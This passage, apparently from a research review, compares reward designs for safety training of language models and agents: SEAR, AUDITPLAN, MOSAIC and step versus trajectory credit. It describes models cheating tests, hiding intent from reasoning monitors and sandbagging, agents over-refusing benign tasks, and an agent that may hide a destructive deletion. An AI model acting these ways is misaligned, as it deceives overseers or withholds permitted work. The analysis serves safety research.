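| Both, each on its own segment | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

Adding the reasoning reward, before assigning any credit by segment, produced about half of the gain in the combined score (0.018 of 0.038) and nearly four fifths of the gain on ClearHarm. The content of the reward therefore mattered about as much as its granularity overall, and more on ClearHarm. After a harmful opening, all three versions did far better than Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.752 on ClearHarm and 0.659 on Fortress.

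The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so unequal rates score higher than equal rates with the same average. Rates of 100% and 80% give 0.906, while 90% on both gives 0.900. A lead of 0.02 could therefore partly reflect a different balance between safety and compliance.

Kim and Kumar also trained only one 1.5-billion-parameter model with this method. Competing rewards made training oscillate, so they ran each version four times and averaged the weights of the four resulting models. This treated the versions equally but left only one final model per version, so there is no measure of how much the scores would vary. They used the same Moderation API to supply the training reward and to grade the answers after harmful openings.

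SEAR also produces reasoning traces that a developer would have to hide, because they can contain harmful material that the answer withholds. In one of the paper's examples, the model works through how to blackmail someone with explicit images before it declines to help.

### Does rewarded reasoning still reveal anything?

A more general objection to rewarding reasoning text is that the text may change to suit the scorer. This could make it less useful to developers, who read it partly to find out what the model is doing.

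In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to read an OpenAI model's reasoning on programming tasks and catch it cheating on the tests that determined its reward. Reading the reasoning could reveal far more cheating than watching only actions and outputs, even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model. The model often stated its plans openly, with thoughts such as "Let's hack". But OpenAI warned that when developers apply strong supervision directly to the reasoning, models can learn to hide their intent and continue misbehaving.

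SEAR rewards harmful reasoning instead of penalizing it, so false alarms are a likelier problem than hidden intent. A monitor can't easily distinguish a harmful plan the model would act on from one it writes only because such plans earn a reward. Kim and Kumar did check that the reasoning is about the prompt. A judge could always pick the right prompt out of ten from the reasoning alone, and it rated the reasoning about as relevant as that of a model trained without the harmful exploration. But reasoning can be about the prompt without influencing the answer.

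One reply is that leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't keep it informative either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained only on whether their final answers were right. It measured whether the answer depended on the reasoning and whether a reader could reach the same answer from the reasoning alone. On some tasks both measures were low at the end of training, and training without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the reasoning leaves out the shortcuts the model takes. Its remedy changes the structure of training but keeps a single reward for the outcome, and no judge reads the reasoning.

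*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) more directly rewards reasoning for being informative. A monitor reads the task and the reasoning, but not the final answer, and predicts whether the model has shown a target behaviour such as sandbagging. Sandbagging here means giving a wrong answer when the model could have given the right one. A separate verifier reads the answer without the reasoning and determines whether the behaviour occurred.

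| | Behaviour occurred | Behaviour did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor predicts it | +4 | −2 |
| Monitor does not predict it | −2 | 0 |

This reward depends on whether the reasoning and the answer match, so a model that hides its intent scores six points lower than one that is open about it. But a model that sandbags openly earns 4, while one that honestly tries earns at most 0, so the reward by itself encourages the sandbagging it was meant to expose. By the paper's own account, neither the zero reward for a correct all-clear nor the KL penalty guarantees that the model will keep its general accuracy.

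These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Reasoning is an imperfect guide even when it isn't rewarded, but the OpenAI result concerns a specific way of making it worse, and whether SEAR does this is untested. A direct test would give a model tasks where it can cheat, both before and after training with SEAR, and compare how often a monitor catches the cheating.

### AUDITPLAN: one score, conditional on the plan

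Long reasoning is also hard to check. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) replaces it with a short plan in a fixed format that a program can read. Before responding, the model labels the request as benign, as a jailbreak (an attempt to get harmful help) or as an attempt to extract hidden instructions. It then commits to answering, refusing or deflecting, and lists its constraints. The developer can log the plan and hide it from the user.

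Each completion still gets one score, and its main part depends on both the plan and the answer:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The model also receives smaller rewards for safety, leakage, the plan, helpfulness and format. A refusal is meant to earn the large reward only if the model has recognised the threat, so a model that calls an ordinary request a jailbreak and refuses it gets no reward for refusing. The largest penalty is for making the right plan and then not following it.

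Oddly, when the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer scores half a point more than a safe one (bottom right of the table). Suppose the model labels a jailbreak as benign in all eight of its responses but still refuses in half of them. The main score then pushes it towards the unsafe answers, unless the smaller rewards favour the refusals by more than half a point. Jampani and colleagues say they meant safe answers with a wrong plan to rank above both malformed outputs and unsafe answers, but the main score alone does not produce that ranking.

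They compared this reward with others on Qwen2.5-3B. Each reinforcement learning run started from a model already trained on sample answers. The test had 300 prompts of each kind.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Successful leaks | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Sample plans and answers only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Reward for the answer, no plan | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
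| Free-form explanation, then answer | 18.9% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| Plan and answer, weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Plan and answer, conditional reward | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they share the same model, data and smaller rewards. In this report's terms, they differ in the content of the reward, since every token of a completion shares one advantage in both. Jampani and colleagues instead describe the difference as one of credit assignment. A weighted sum lets a model make up for a bad plan with a good answer, which the conditional reward mostly prevents. Separate scores for the plan and the answer couldn't express that condition unless one of the scores also depended on the other part.

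The figures for the conditional reward are averages of three runs, while the other versions had one run each. The benign prompts came from a general chat dataset, so a refusal rate of 2% is weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Single runs on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters gave similar results, with 10.2% and 8.7% of jailbreaks succeeding.

The plan was also less reliable than the answers. In the 3B runs, the threat label was correct 72% of the time, and the answer matched the planned action 80% of the time. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the plan controls the answer, and Jampani and colleagues do not claim that it does. A stronger test would be to overwrite the plan and check whether the answer changes, as *ShallowDefend* did with its model's safety decision.

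### Judging an agent's whole trajectory

For agents, the order of events matters as well as the result. One agent may refuse a malicious instruction immediately, while another follows it up to the password page before stopping. Both may end in the same state, but the second took a much larger risk.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) builds this preference into the judge. Microsoft's MOSAIC system trains an agent to plan, optionally write a safety check, and then either act or call a refusal tool that ends the task. The judge, a language model, reads two complete trajectories for the same task and chooses the safer and more appropriate one. Each task has four trajectories, and each trajectory gets a point for every comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalize long turns.

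Take four attempts at a task with a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. A pass/fail judge that looks only at the final state might pass three of them:

| What the agent does | Pass/fail score | Advantage | Comparisons won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Opens a suspicious link, then refuses | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Stops at the password page | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
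| Enters the password | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The comparisons distinguish early refusal from late abort but still give one score per trajectory. The improvement is in the score's resolution and content.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen2.5-7B of replacing the comparisons with a direct score for each trajectory. The model refused 87% of harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark with comparisons and 79% with direct scores. Attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 42% of the time with comparisons and 51% with direct scores. However, on the benchmark for such attacks, the model completed slightly fewer benign tasks with comparisons (84%) than with direct scores (89%).

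The full method didn't make every model safer. Training cut Phi-4's refusals of benign tasks from 43% to 19%, but it also cut refusals of harmful tasks from 94% to 88% and raised the success rate of attacks through the prompt from 19% to 28%. On Qwen3-4B, completed benign tasks rose from 44% to 85%, but the trained model wrote the explicit safety check on only 0.1% of turns, so the check can hardly explain the gain. Some of the benefit needs no training. Giving GPT-4o the same structure, including the refusal tool, cut its harm score from 0.31 to 0.07, though it began to refuse 19% of benign tasks.

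Other agent safety methods also combine their checks into a single reward. Loye and colleagues average their yes-or-no criteria, while *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that depend on the type of threat. If a request is malicious, the agent must refuse and make no tool call. If it is sensitive, the agent must ask the user first, and the training environment replies yes or no at random. The agent gets the reward only if it asked and then followed the reply. This rule checks a sequence of steps, but the reward shows only whether the whole sequence was right.

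### One unsafe call in ten steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to free up space on a server. At step 4, it deletes a folder without looking inside, and the folder held the only backup. At step 5, it notices and tells the user, and it does the remaining steps properly. Zhang notes more generally that when one tool call at turn 3 is wrong, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

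If three other attempts at the task are safe, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.58 and the failed attempt −1.73. How much damage the single score does depends on where a step falls:

| Steps of the failed attempt | One score per trajectory | A score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, the same in all four attempts | The pushes cancel | No penalty |
| 4, the careless deletion | −1.73 | Penalty |
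| 5–10, after the deletion | −1.73 | No penalty, and possibly credit for telling the user |

If a judge fails the whole trajectory because of the deletion, nothing the agent does afterwards changes its reward. The agent learns to avoid the mistake, but not whether to admit it or hide it once it has happened. A judge that scores individual steps could teach that.

A score shared by all of an agent's steps can also reward careless ones. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) notes that when a search agent succeeds on an easy question, the outcome reward also reinforces tool calls it didn't need. The paper proposes crediting each segment with the change in expected success from its start to its end. The same problem affects safety when an agent deletes a folder without checking its contents. If the folder happens to be empty, the task succeeds, and the outcome reward makes the agent more likely to delete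 folders unchecked.

But a step can look harmless on its own. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to list the directories under a server's root folder, then in a later turn asks it to delete them one by one. The second request is dangerous because of what the first one listed. A step judge therefore needs the history, just as a sentence judge needs the earlier sentences. The paper trains agents on sample actions that follow such histories. It discards any history in which the harm has already happened, because the next action can no longer prevent it, but this also removes examples that could teach an agent to admit the harm it caused.

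Two studies train safety at single steps. *SafeBranch* (2026), which studies agents that act in physical settings such as kitchens, argues that task success depends on the whole trajectory but safety depends on a few steps. It calls a step safety-critical if the agent could continue the task either safely or unsafely and the choice determines whether the trajectory is safe. In one example, an agent completes its task of moving a peach from the fridge to a plate, and its only mistake is choosing a dirty plate. *COMPASS* (2026) takes a similar approach with search agents. A model finds the unsafe action in a trajectory and writes a safe replacement, and DPO then trains the agent to prefer the replacement at that point.

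Both methods learn from pairs of alternatives, so they support putting the training signal on the decisive step. They are weaker evidence about step-level rewards in reinforcement learning, where the agent must find the safe action itself and a judge must score every step it tries.

The best controlled comparison of step and trajectory credit within reinforcement learning measures task success, not safety. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Trajectory credit compares the final results of eight attempts at a task. Step credit compares how well different attempts went after reaching the same observation. Both methods use the same outcome, so neither requires an additional judgment.

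| Credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture (half each) | 93.1% |
| Mixture that varies by step | 96.9% |
| Same varying weights, assigned to steps at random | 88.5% |

Step credit alone did no better than trajectory credit. Each step has few comparable steps in other attempts, so its credit estimate is noisy, and attempts that share an observation may have reached it by different routes. The errors in step credit and trajectory credit partly offset each other, which is why even a fixed mixture of the two gained seven points. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

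The varying mixture gives step credit more weight when the agent's response was more surprising, meaning the agent had assigned it a lower probability. A response of average surprise for its trajectory gets 75% step credit, and one twice as surprising gets 100%. This rule could miss the steps that matter most for safety. An agent that habitually deletes folders without looking assigns that action a high probability, so the deletion would get less step credit than an unusual but harmless command.
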